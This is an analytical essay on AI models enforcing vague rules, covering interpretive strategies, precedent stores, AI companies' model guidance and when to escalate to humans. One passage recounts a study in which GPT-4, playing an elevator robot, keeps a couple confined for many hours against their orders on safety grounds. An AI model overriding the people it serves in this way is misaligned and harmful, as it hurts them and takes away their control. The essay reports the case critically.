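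The rephrasing probably explains part of this disagreement. Under Anthropic's principles, a model judged which of two replies did better by some value, and that question usually has an answer. It is much harder to say whether a reply about a spreadsheet formula "clearly recognizes" a right to equality. Still, many real rules are absolute rather than comparative, and a policy owner who tells users that posts "must be respectful" has the same problem.

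He and colleagues also tested whether models favour a narrow or broad reading by default. They instructed each model to read every rule narrowly, by the ordinary meaning of its words, and then broadly, by its purpose. Where the two instructions produced opposite answers, they checked which one matched the model's answer without either instruction. All five models favoured the broad reading overall, but this varied by rule. Most models read a ban on offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly.

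This looks inconsistent with the finding by Nunes and colleagues that a rule's text affected models about twice as much as its purpose. The difference may come from the rules themselves. A reply about cooking pasta does nothing to "minimize existential risks for humanity", so it breaks that rule if the rule is read literally, and any sensible judge would look to the purpose. Reading "No dogs" literally doesn't lead to such an absurd result. If this is right, a policy owner has to test a model on the rule in question, because a general test can't establish whether the model will favor that rule's text or its purpose.

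### Prescribing a strategy

In the next experiment, He and colleagues gave all five judges the same interpretive strategy and measured whether the judges agreed more. They tested 12 strategies on the five rules with the most disagreement: the narrow and broad readings, and ten based on more specific canons. The figures below are average entropies in bits.

| Duty, in short | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Best of the 12 |
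|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (surplusage) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (negative implication) |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad, or harmonious reading) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (harmonious reading) |

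Most strategies reduced disagreement on most rules. The narrow reading produced more agreement on two of the rules and the broad reading on the other three, so the results favour neither side of the old debate. Even the best strategy left a good deal of disagreement. For the duty to recognise equality, 0.55 bits of disagreement remained, which is equivalent to a lone dissenter on three out of four conversations.

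The table probably overstates how much the choice of strategy matters. Because He and colleagues selected the rules on which the judges disagreed most with no strategy, almost any change to the prompt was likely to lower some of the figures. They didn't test an irrelevant instruction as a control, but one of the 12 strategies comes close. Under the consistent-usage canon, a judge gives a repeated term the same meaning throughout, yet the one-sentence rule about assumptions and the rule about human control repeat no term that could matter. The canon still reduced entropy from 0.59 to 0.48 on the first rule and from 0.64 to 0.50 on the second. The prompt for every strategy also included a reminder that rules contain ambiguities which the judges must resolve. Some of the benefit may come from that reminder, or just from a longer prompt.

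A strategy can also create disagreement in cases where the judges had agreed. To account for this, He and colleagues subtracted the average disagreement a strategy introduced into agreed cases from the average it removed from disputed ones. For the duty to desire only humanity's benefit, surplusage was the only one of the 12 strategies that removed more on average than it introduced. The others look helpful in the table because the judges initially agreed on only 14 percent of conversations, so few could become disputed. New disagreement would matter much more under a rule that works well in most cases.

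Another of the paper's results complicates the remedy. In a separate test, the researchers gave a single Qwen model the different strategies to see how much its answers depended on the method. For the equality rule, the method made almost no difference. The entropy across strategies was 0.029, among the lowest of the 56 rules. Yet the five models disagreed most on this rule, so their disagreement apparently didn't come from a difference between textualism and purposivism. They may have had different thresholds for "clearly", or different ideas of what equality involves, and an instruction about method doesn't address either.

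### Rewriting the rule

If a rule's wording is the problem, the policy owner can change it. He et al. also automated this rewriting. They chose the five rules whose outcomes depended most on the interpretive strategy, and formed a panel of interpreters by running one Qwen model under each of the 12 strategies. A smaller Qwen model rewrote the rules in two ways.

In the first, the rewriting model received a rule along with three conversations on which the interpreters had disagreed. It proposed ten new versions, the panel applied each to a set of difficult conversations, and the version with the lowest entropy went into the next round. The process stopped when a round improved the average by less than 0.01, or after ten rounds. The second way used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score. The score was

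0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original wording.

The best revisions eliminated nearly all the disagreement among the 12 interpreters on the 5,000 test conversations. For example, the original rule "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" had an entropy of 0.413, the same as if one interpreter had dissented on every conversation. Its revision, which requires the reply to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity," scored 0.033, the same as if one interpreter had dissented on about 8 percent of conversations.

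It is hard to see why the second sentence should be so much clearer than the first, since "prioritize" is no more exact than "minimize". Perhaps the new wording gives all 12 interpreters the same simple reason to pass an ordinary reply, or to fail it. Entropy would be equally low in both cases. The interpreters were also all the same model, following different instructions. The equality rule had almost no entropy by that measure even before it was rewritten, yet five different models disagreed about it. An agency that changes its model supplier might therefore find that a rule with a score of 0.033 is as disputed as it was before the rewrite.

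A more basic objection is that making a rule clearer may change what it requires. One original rule read "discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment". Its revision replaced this duty with a ban, "must not promote or condone" the same things, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. (The paper's discussion describes this change in reverse, but its list of original and revised rules gives the order stated here.) A neutral answer to a student who asks how the Roman slave trade worked arguably breaks the original rule, because it doesn't oppose slavery, but it plainly satisfies the new one.

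Two of the other four chosen revisions make the same change, from "respect" certain rights to "not infringe" or not violate them. This makes agreement easy because most conversations have nothing to do with torture or freedom of assembly, and so satisfy any ban on promoting or violating something. The new rules may well be better, but they no longer support the view that chatbots should speak up against cruelty, even though nobody argued against that view.

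He and colleagues checked for changes of meaning by asking seven people whether each revision departed substantially from the original, and kept only revisions that a majority accepted. The scores for the torture rule imply that one or two of the seven thought its meaning had changed significantly. Reviewers accepted only one of the five revisions from the first method. For example, that method had turned a duty to minimise long-term risks for humanity into a duty to include an original "safety-promoting song or rhyme". The second method's similarity term offers some protection, but it counts changed characters, and adding "not" can reverse a rule's meaning while changing very few.

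An agency that replaced "good cause" with a doctor's note would make the same mistake without any machine learning. The paper acknowledges that its procedure does not guarantee a result faithful to the rule-maker's intent. It would be better to use the entropy score to find rules that enforcers disagree about and show the disputed cases to the policy owner, who can decide what the rule should have been.

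### Even a speed limit needs interpretation

Exact wording doesn't remove the need for choices either. Robohub's *we robot conference 2 law as algorithm* describes the experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti in which the 52 programmers' speeding software issued such different tickets. The data came from a sensor that recorded a car's actual speed over an hour-long commute. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains why the task looked easy. Speeding is a strict-liability offence, so the driver's reasons make no difference, and a program seems to need only to compare two numbers.

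A sensor takes readings continuously, while a police officer with a speed gun takes one, so the programmers had to decide how to count offences. According to a passage from the researchers' paper quoted in *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), a programmer could treat every reading above the limit as a separate offence or an unbroken run of them as one, and could also take account of how long the speeding lasted. If a sensor took one reading a second, a driver who sped for ten minutes would have committed 600 offences under the first method and one under the second. The legislators hadn't chosen between these methods, and had no reason to when only police officers measured speed.

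These programmers differed over a rule with a numerical speed limit, whereas the models in the study by He and colleagues differed over words like "caution" and "equality". The limit defined how fast was too fast but not what counted as one offence, and nobody had noticed that this was vague until a machine had to apply the rule.

*When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a similar case, the regulation of tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. It argues that because the regulation is often unclear, programmers rather than legislators end up deciding what is legal. It proposes that laws which computers enforce should be as precise as mathematics, and considers making the software itself the official law. Such precision is sensible for driving hours, since a legislature can define a rest break to the minute, but defining "good cause" that precisely would bring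 back the closed list of excuses.

### What AI companies tell their models

AI companies have to decide how one model should interpret instructions from many people. OpenAI does this in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it revised on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the revision, says that models should understand what people intend and value well enough to judge sensibly in situations their instructions don't cover, without departing from human intent or escaping oversight.

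The Spec starts with a hierarchy in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), when an instruction is unclear, the model should follow its spirit as well as its letter and consider other evidence of what its author wants. The model should satisfy every plausible reading if it can, and seek clarification as needed.

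OpenAI warns in the Spec that a model which follows instructions "only literally" fails in cases that people did not fully anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgment with its own. For example, a model may point out that a user might later regret an angry email, but it should not act as if the user had already decided against sending it. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and to its own, including the Spec.

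In March 2026, before this revision, OpenAI gave a reason for such restraint in *our approach to the model spec*. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI also told models to use the Spec's preamble, which states the Spec's goals, when it is unclear how the Spec applies. This is a limited kind of purposivism, in which the purpose comes from a published text.

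In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions. Where the constitution is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, considering the text, the company's explanations and its broader intentions. This resembles Dworkin's view that principles still bind a judge when no rule settles the case. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks that the October revision, if anything, increased the difference.

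The constitution also says that if a business using Claude gives it conflicting instructions, Claude should lean towards the more cautious one. That works well for a chatbot deciding whether to discuss something risky. It works less well for a benefits agency, where either choice could count as cautious, since stopping a payment protects public money and continuing it helps the claimant pay rent.

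Neither company wrote its guidance mainly for enforcers. A model that is helping someone write a letter can offer two versions or ask which was meant, but an AI enforcer can't both stop a woman's benefit and continue it. The enforcer must interpret the agency's wishes, while the claimant, who bears the consequences, gives it no instructions. Faithfulness to human intent therefore protects her only as far as the agency intended to protect her. OpenAI also concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), so a policy owner can't assume that a model will read its rules in the way the Spec describes.

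### Letter and spirit put to the test

Judging by a rule's purpose makes the most sense when nobody foresaw the facts. If a rule lists three excuses and flooding isn't one of them, an enforcer who follows only the text would refuse a claimant whose street had flooded, and the agency would probably be embarrassed to learn of it. Language models also seem reasonably good at recognising what a rule is for.

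The opening example in He and colleagues' paper shows how this can go wrong. They told GPT-4 that it was a robot operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm, and the Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a strict lockdown. A couple then got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 closed the doors and kept the elevator where it was, for the couple's safety.

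After eight hours of shouting and calls for help, GPT-4 still would not release the couple. After sixteen hours, with one of the passengers crying, it kept the doors closed but proposed telling the building's management. According to the paper's introduction, GPT-4 eventually released them because continued confinement risked doing more harm than good, but the transcript in the appendix ends with the couple still inside.

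The text is partly at fault here, though a textualist could present the case as purposivism out of control. The First Law forbids harm through inaction, and the hierarchy puts it above the couple's orders. The decision depended on the vague word "harm". GPT-4 identified imprisonment as a possible harm at the start, then rated it the lesser one. Neither the words of the law nor its protective purpose determined that rating. If the rule had included a tie-breaker saying that a robot in doubt must not confine anyone, the couple would have reached the lobby. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also uses Asimov's stories as a warning. He doubts that telling a model to do what its instructor means ultimately avoids the problem, though he grants that language models are good at this and that it helps.

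Following the text closely helps the people under a rule, because they can read the words but can only guess at an enforcer's theory of the purpose. Most rules also have several purposes. An agency that requires appointments may want to help people find work, to save money and to satisfy a minister, and an enforcer that consults "the purpose" has to choose one. But the text of a vague rule leaves many cases undecided. The dictionary definition of "good cause" doesn't specify how hard someone must try to get to an appointment before a breakdown excuses missing it, so a model told to follow only the text has to rely on something outside it. The model will then present its own judgment as the meaning of the words, which is harder to challenge than a decision openly based on the rule's purpose.

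An enforcer should consider only the readings that the rule's text permits, and should use the rule's purpose to choose among them if the policy owner has written that purpose down. If doubt remains, it should apply a tie-breaker that the policy owner fixed in advance. Scalia and Garner's canon on purpose has this form, since it favours the reading that furthers a document's purpose only among readings that the text permits. The "broad" instruction that He and colleagues based on it goes further and allows a judge to depart from the literal text. A human judge may sometimes have the authority to do that, but an AI enforcer has only the discretion that the rule leaves it, which does not include deciding against the text.

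A drawback of this arrangement is that, if the agency has adopted the closed list, the enforcer would have to refuse the woman with the broken car, even if it could tell that the agency had forgotten about cars. The agency therefore has good reason to write "such as" before its list of excuses, and to let officials correct the list when a case like hers turns up. But the software still shouldn't ignore the list, because the next exception it invents may be one that the agency left out on purpose.

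## Treating like cases alike

A language model normally decides each case with no memory of the last one, so it can excuse one broken-down car and refuse to excuse the next. For *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 310 requests meant to be close calls under nine public policies, such as the rules for returning a video game to the online store Steam. They put each request to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash four times. On 65 of them, about one in five, the model approved at least once and refused at least once.

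An engineer can turn off most of the randomness behind these flips, and the model will then usually give the same answer for an identical file. But claimants word their letters differently, and the model may still reach different decisions on two descriptions of the same breakdown. Human enforcers also struggle to be consistent. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran workshops with 33 moderation professionals, who considered consistency part of good moderation. Blackwell also notes that front-line moderators decide in seconds, under complex policies that often change.

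### Deciding by precedent

Courts face this problem too, since many judges apply the same law. Common-law countries address it through *stare decisis*, the doctrine that a court should follow earlier rulings. This narrows the interpretations open to a judge, according to He and colleagues. The doctrine has force only if judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with, according to a definition Caputo quotes.

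An AI enforcer can work in much the same way. At the benefits agency, the procedure would have five steps:

1. Store. The agency keeps each decided case with its facts, outcome and reason, and notes who decided it and under which version of the policy.
2. Retrieve. When a new letter arrives, software finds the stored cases nearest to it. It usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
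3. Compare. The enforcer states what the new case shares with each retrieved case and how it differs, and says which of these points matter under the rule.
4. Follow or distinguish. If no difference matters, the enforcer adopts the earlier outcome. If one does, it explains why the precedent doesn't apply, which lawyers call distinguishing it.
5. Record. The new decision and its reason go into the store.

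The hard part is deciding which cases are alike. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that a precedent binds only when the cases match on legally significant facts, and that similar wording doesn't show that they do. "My car broke down on the way to my appointment" and "my car broke down a month before my appointment" are almost the same sentence, but the second claimant had a month to make other plans. A third claimant, whose train stopped in a tunnel, uses different words but has the same excuse as the first.

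### Case Law Grounding and a successor

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) was an early test of the idea. It used past decisions to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and toxicity ratings from 1 to 5 that two groups of users had given social media posts. For each new item, software retrieved the 15 most similar past ones. A person or GPT-4 Turbo marked the ones that applied, and the most common outcome among those became the decision. For comparison, other people and the same model decided from written guidelines. The 95 participants were members of the communities or people with similar experience of toxic posts.

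In four of the five groups, people matched the group's real decisions 16 to 23 percentage points more often with precedents than with guidelines, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 21 to 33 points more often. In the fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels, the gains of 3 points for people and 11 for GPT-4 Turbo could have been due to chance.

Participants also gave a final decision, which didn't have to follow the precedents they had picked. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, Chen and Zhang detected no advantage over guidelines for these free decisions. On r/AmItheAsshole, only the free decisions showed an advantage. So showing people similar cases mostly wasn't enough without requiring them to follow those cases.

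These results are promising, but the evidence is limited. The human figure for r/Coronavirus rests on ten comments and the one for r/Games on twenty. Accuracy on Reddit also meant agreement with the moderators' decisions, whether or not they had applied their own rules properly, and that measure favors a method that copies past decisions. The model also didn't have to look for differences between a precedent and the new comment. The prompt defined a relevant precedent as one with "some similarities" to the new comment, and the stored precedents didn't include reasons for the decisions.

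*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) describes a much larger version built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, with 40,000 decided posts about hostility between men and women. Each stored case has a label, a reason and its own similarity threshold. The software retrieves the 16 cases nearest to a new post, and each one that meets its threshold counts as a vote. If none does, the post goes to a human. A case whose hostility is only implied gets a stricter threshold, so it counts only for posts that closely match it, which is a crude way of distinguishing cases in advance. The reasons are for auditors and don't affect the vote.

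### Bluesky's policy as instructions or examples

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) again compared rules with examples, using far stronger models. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky themselves, then gave models either Bluesky's policy, which they divided into 177 rules, or a set of past decisions on ten safe posts and ten posts for each of nine kinds of violation.

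They scored the models by precision, the share of flagged posts that really broke the policy, and recall, the share of violating posts that the model flagged. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with typical examples of each violation. Bluesky's own moderation service scored 0.22. Only about 25 of the posts broke the policy, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is not meaningful, but the gap to Bluesky's service is too wide to dismiss. Examples cost nearly three times as much as instructions with Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6, and most of the open-weight models did worse with examples.

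Examples beat written rules on Reddit but only matched them on Bluesky, partly because the Bluesky test used better models and probably also because Bluesky's text was better. Adding Bluesky's detailed notes on what each label covers and exempts raised F1 scores by up to 25 percent. The tests also defined correct answers differently. Reddit's past decisions served as the answers there, which favoured models that had been shown past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues labelled their posts by applying Bluesky's written definitions, so their test favours models given those definitions.

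Models that read the full policy mostly agreed. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 scored 0.78 on an agreement statistic where 1 is perfect. When given typical examples, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 scored 0.82. Because the two scores come from different pairs of models, they aren't enough to tell which method produces more agreement.

Two models could still agree on a label for different reasons, so the researchers asked each one to quote the parts of the policy behind its decision. They then ranked the rules by how often each model cited them. The rankings for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had a correlation of 0.82 when the models chose the same label and 0.58 when they chose different labels. Models that agree therefore seem to rely on the same parts of the policy. But the comparison uses totals over many posts, so the models could have cited different rules for the same post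 and still had similar totals.

The models' disagreements look like those between people. One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma 4 labeled it a threat, citing the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen3.5 labeled it safe, citing the protection for provocative political opinion. Two of the researchers often disagreed about which model had decided such cases better.

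### How examples mislead

The Bluesky study used the same typical examples for every post. Majumdar and colleagues also tried retrieval, which chooses the examples most similar to each new post, but it did worse than choosing examples at random. Across ten models, the share of harmless random posts flagged was 13.6 percent with typical examples, 17.2 percent with random examples and 28.7 percent with the most similar ones. False alarms for rudeness rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with the most similar ones.

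Their choice of examples may explain this. They searched for similar posts only among those Bluesky had labelled as violations, then added ten safe ones. They therefore gave the model a harmless joke with a swear word alongside the rudest posts that resembled it, but without the similar jokes that Bluesky had left alone. A store of harassment cases should include insults that moderators allowed as well as those they removed.

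Yao and colleagues found a subtler problem by changing the facts and the recorded decisions of past cases separately. In one test, a customer wants a refund for a co-operative game after an update removed the co-operative mode. She has played for three hours, and Steam guarantees refunds only under two, so the decision is discretionary. The model also saw three refused requests with the same complaint, all of which a careful enforcer would have distinguished from hers: one was for in-game currency, one came from a player banned for cheating, and one came from a player with 120 hours in the game. DeepSeek refused the new request in all six tries. When the researchers changed the three recorded refusals to approvals, it approved the request in all six, once explaining that it was deciding "as in similar past cases".

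The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate, in percent, over the 65 borderline requests. Without past cases it was 55.1.

| Recorded decisions | Facts of past cases support approval | Facts of past cases support refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All approved | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| Not shown | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| All refused | 5.6 | 28.7 |

Recorded decisions make an agent more likely to decide a new case the same way, as a precedent should, but the facts of the recorded cases have the opposite effect. Three hours of play looks like a lot next to three customers who played for under two. This effect might be a sensible correction if it mainly applied to requests that deserved refusal, but it was about as strong on requests that human judges would have approved. Even correctly decided cases lowered the approval rate, to 44 percent when they were approvals and 29 percent when they were refusals, which should worry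 anyone building a case store. An accurate store evidently doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, though part of the drop may come from simply having a lookup tool in the prompt.

When the past cases were variants of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 43 points to 9, while the distorting effect of the facts was still 22 points. A small store of past cases, which rarely contains a close match, may therefore distort decisions more than it guides them.

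Past decisions on closely matching cases strongly influence new ones, so it matters how people made them. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four codes, covering office clothes, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and forum comments. Each code prohibited three features and was tested on 2,000 items. Twenty people answered factual questions about each item, such as whether a dog was large, without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation whenever a person ticked any of the three features. Twenty others read the code and said whether the item broke it.

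In all four settings, people reported more violations when they answered factual questions than when they judged the rule itself, though logically the two methods should give the same result. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. People seem to give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to a verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on both sets of labels. Those trained on factual labels were harsher than people who judged the rule itself, and they lost as much accuracy as if someone had corrupted 20 to 40 percent of the training labels.

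Those were small classifiers, not language models reading precedents. Still, a platform could easily fill its store of precedents by asking contractors "does this post contain an insult?" and recording every yes as harassment. The platform should instead ask them whether the post breaks the rule.

### One insult and two precedents

Suppose the stranger in the harassment case had posted a recipe, and the user had replied by calling her a brainless cow. The platform's store has two similar cases. In March, a moderator left up a reply that called someone a brainless pig during an argument about football, on the grounds that one message isn't harassment. In June, the appeals team removed a reply that mocked a woman's weight under her holiday photo, because she had done nothing to provoke it.

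A search by wording will probably rank the March case first. When precedents split evenly, Chen and Zhang's method adopts the outcome of the nearest one, and CaseLaw also breaks ties by similarity. Either method would then leave the insult up because of the word "brainless", which is irrelevant under the rule.

Comparing the facts instead favors removing the new post. All three cases involve a single message. The new post uses the same insult as the March one, which is irrelevant, and it was unprovoked, like the June one, which matters if the ban exists to protect people from unwanted abuse. But the reason given in March, that one message is never harassment, also covers the new case and implies that the June decision was wrong. The enforcer can't follow the reasons for both decisions, but it can keep both outcomes by limiting the March reason to insults traded in an argument. It would then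 remove the new post.

Whether the enforcer may do that depends on who decided the earlier cases. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a legal example, in which a UK Supreme Court ruling can bind the High Court but a High Court ruling can't bind the Supreme Court. If the appeals team speaks for the policy owner, its decision outranks the moderator's, and the enforcer can narrow the March reason to fit. If two moderators of equal rank made the decisions, an enforcer that narrowed either one's reason would be choosing the platform's definition of harassment on its own. Caputo notes that judges turn to justice or policy when their precedents support several outcomes. An AI enforcer should use the policy owner's tie-breaker or escalate the question.

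In the first situation, the agent's record might read: "I removed the message. I followed the June case, which involved an unprovoked insult. The March case was different because it involved a mutual argument. I read 'harassment' to include a single message." The next enforcer can then see which reading of "harassment" it is inheriting.

### When the first decision was wrong

Precedent gives early cases more influence than they deserve. If the benefits agency's enforcer used a case store, it would retrieve the 30 earlier refusals when the next claimant wrote that their car had broken down. Those refusals look like independent confirmations, but they all repeat one interpretation and omit the point that the enforcer overlooked. Lu and colleagues warn that near-identical cases with the same labelling error can outvote the other cases. A sensible precaution is to make a decision binding only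 after the policy owner has approved it, and to count a repeated reason once.

The policy owner can also overrule a precedent. Even the US Supreme Court, in a passage Caputo quotes, calls following precedent a norm but "not an inexorable command". The enforcer shouldn't have this power, because precedents would then bind it only when it already agreed with them. Overruling is more useful with a written store of precedents than it is among clerks, because the agency can find and reopen every decision that relied on the bad reason.

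Someone has to notice a mistaken precedent before it can be overruled, and an expiry date helps with that. A precedent might stop binding after a year unless the policy owner renews it. This suits moderation, where a word used as a slur one year may be used as a joke the next. But two users who post the same words a day apart, on either side of the expiry date, may get different answers, so it is better for the date to trigger a review than to end the precedent automatically.

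Software can do some of the checking. Yao and colleagues falsified a quarter of the decisions in a store of past cases, choosing the cases that retrieval ranked highest. This moved a net 40 in every 100 new decisions toward the false entries. When a model first re-decided each retrieved case from its facts, the figure fell to between 5 and 10. The improvement fell short of their goal when they placed the false entries at random and used the measure they had planned in advance, which also counts the checking model's own errors.

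However, if a model's new opinion replaces the stored decision, past decisions no longer constrain later ones, and the agency is back to judging each case afresh. The check works better if it sends doubtful precedents to the policy owner.

When a policy changes, stored cases have to be decided again. Lu and colleagues tested a change that added exemptions and altered the correct label of 10,000 out of 50,000 posts. After they updated the library, CaseLaw's average precision fell from 84.6 to 82.9 percent and its recall from 83.9 to 82.8 percent. A model fine-tuned under the old policy and not retrained fell from about 77 percent on both measures to about 65 percent. Updating the library lets the company avoid retraining a model, but someone still has to decide the cases. If the library changed in the same proportion as the whole collection, about 8,000 stored cases needed new labels, which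 expert moderators had supplied.

### The same mistake for everyone

Two hundred clerks make different mistakes, so a claimant refused by one may succeed with another. A single model makes the same mistake for everybody in the same position. If every agency or platform uses that model, they will all wrongly refuse the same claimants.

Buying from several suppliers may help less than hoped, because the models in the Bluesky study often agreed. But much of that agreement was on correct answers, so it doesn't show how often the models make the same mistakes.

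Mistakes that a model makes uniformly are harder to correct than mistakes that clerks make at random. If clerks wrongly refuse a tenth of claimants at random, just as many people lose their money as when a model wrongly refuses a tenth for a shared reason, so one could argue that random mistakes are no fairer. But a claimant refused at random can apply again with fair prospects, while one refused by the model will fail every time, including on any appeal that goes to the same model.

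A better reply is that a uniform mistake is easier to correct, since overruling one precedent changes the outcome for everyone, whereas the agency would have to retrain its clerks one by one. But someone has to find the mistake first, with no disagreements between clerks to draw attention to it. The agency therefore needs people to decide a sample of cases without seeing the model's answer or its precedents. It also has to apply the correction to past cases, because changing the reading only for future claimants would not help the 30 people it has already refused.

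## When to act, ask for facts or hand the case over

The benefits agency's enforcer could have avoided its 30 refusals by asking an official, before the first one, whether a claimant must phone when her car breaks down. But an enforcer that asked about everything would leave the agency with as much work as before. The enforcer needs a way to tell which doubts are worth raising, and with whom.

### Three kinds of doubt

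An enforcer can be unsure because it lacks a fact, because the rule is unclear, or because its own reasoning is unreliable. A system that labels all these cases "low confidence" and sends them to one review queue will waste much of the reviewers' time.

Suppose the claimant's letter doesn't mention whether she could have taken a bus. A reviewer who rereads the letter won't find out, so the enforcer should check a timetable or ask her. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) built a model judge for factual questions. It answers from its own knowledge if it is confident enough, searches the web if it isn't, and flags the question for a human only if it is still unsure after searching. With a target error rate of 20 percent, one of their models settled about 45 percent of a set of trivia questions without searching.

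Models are worse at asking people. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks with missing facts. The models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that would change the best plan and 32 to 41 percent of similarly worded facts that would not, so they were only slightly better at finding the facts that mattered. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for a user, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5 percent of information tasks (23.0 and 11.8 percent). Across all models, more than half of the 609 questions were about something the user had already said.

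People also give incomplete answers. When a model in *From Questions to Decisions* proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent of replies from a simulated user. An agency that tests its enforcer on simulated claimants will overrate it. The enforcer should ask a question only when the answer could change its decision, and it should name the fact it needs. "Was there a bus you could have taken?" will get a more useful reply than "Do you have anything to add?"

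If she replies that taking the bus would have made her 40 minutes late, the facts are complete and the remaining question is what "good cause" requires. A reviewer who decides the case alone will be making policy for one claimant. The enforcer should ask the policy owner once, store the answer as a precedent and apply it to every later claimant in that position.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a moderation system that separates doubt about the evidence from doubt about the rule's definitions. The model can return yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Cases with inconclusive evidence go to senior reviewers, while an inconclusive definition prompts the company to update its guidelines or retrain the model. The models returned the inconclusive answers in fewer than 5 percent of cases, which may mean that few cases were unclear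 or that the models seldom detected the unclear ones.

The third doubt arises when the facts are complete and the rule is clear, but the model's answer changes if someone rewords the letter. Neither the claimant nor the policy owner can fix that, so a second model or a human has to check the decision.

There is reason not to trust a model's answer when asked which kind of doubt it has. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examined how models sort conditions by whether an automatic verifier can check them. Models gave confident, opposite answers about the hard conditions, though they should all have been unsure if those conditions were simply ambiguous. The same model also reversed its answer when the wording changed but the meaning didn't.

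A better test is to rerun the case with one thing changed. If the decision depends on whether the enforcer assumes there was a bus, the enforcer needs to find out whether there was one. If the decision differs between two readings the text permits, the policy owner should choose one. If merely rewording the letter changes the decision, the reasoning is unreliable. A few extra runs cost far less than a human review.

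### What each mistake costs

Some uncertainty will remain, and the enforcer must decide whether to act on it. Let *p* be the probability that the authorised interpreter (the policy owner, or someone it has appointed to speak for it) would find that a post breaks the rule. Suppose that wrongly removing a post costs 4, missing a violation costs 1 and a human review costs 0.3. The units don't matter, only the ratios. The expected costs are:

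- leave the post up: *p* × 1
- remove it: (1 − *p*) × 4
- send it to review: 0.3

Without review, the system should remove the post when 4(1 − *p*) is less than *p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.8. With review, it should leave the post up when *p* is below 0.3, because leaving it up then has a lower expected loss than a review. It should remove the post when 4(1 − *p*) is below 0.3, that is, when *p* is above 0.925, and escalate it when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.925.

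The system would remove a post with an 85 percent chance of being a violation under the first arrangement and send it to a human under the second. Review is most valuable when the chance of a violation is 80 percent, not 50 percent, because the expected loss from the better of the two actions is highest there, at 0.8. If the loss from reviewing a case were greater than 0.8, the system should never escalate.

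This is a version of the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites two papers on it by C. K. Chow, one from 1957 on character recognition and one from 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents the simplest form of Chow's rule, in which either error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*, so the classifier declines whenever *p* is between *c* and 1 − *c*. If review has a loss of 0.3, the range is 0.3 to 0.7. If wrongful removal then has four times the loss, the upper limit rises to 0.925.

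Chow assumed that the probabilities were known, but in practice they usually aren't. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) found large errors when testing a cheap commercial model on 142,658 public comments that people had rated for toxicity. When the model gave a comment a 97 percent chance of being toxic, only 49 percent of raters on average had called it toxic. Under the thresholds above, the system would have removed all those comments without review.

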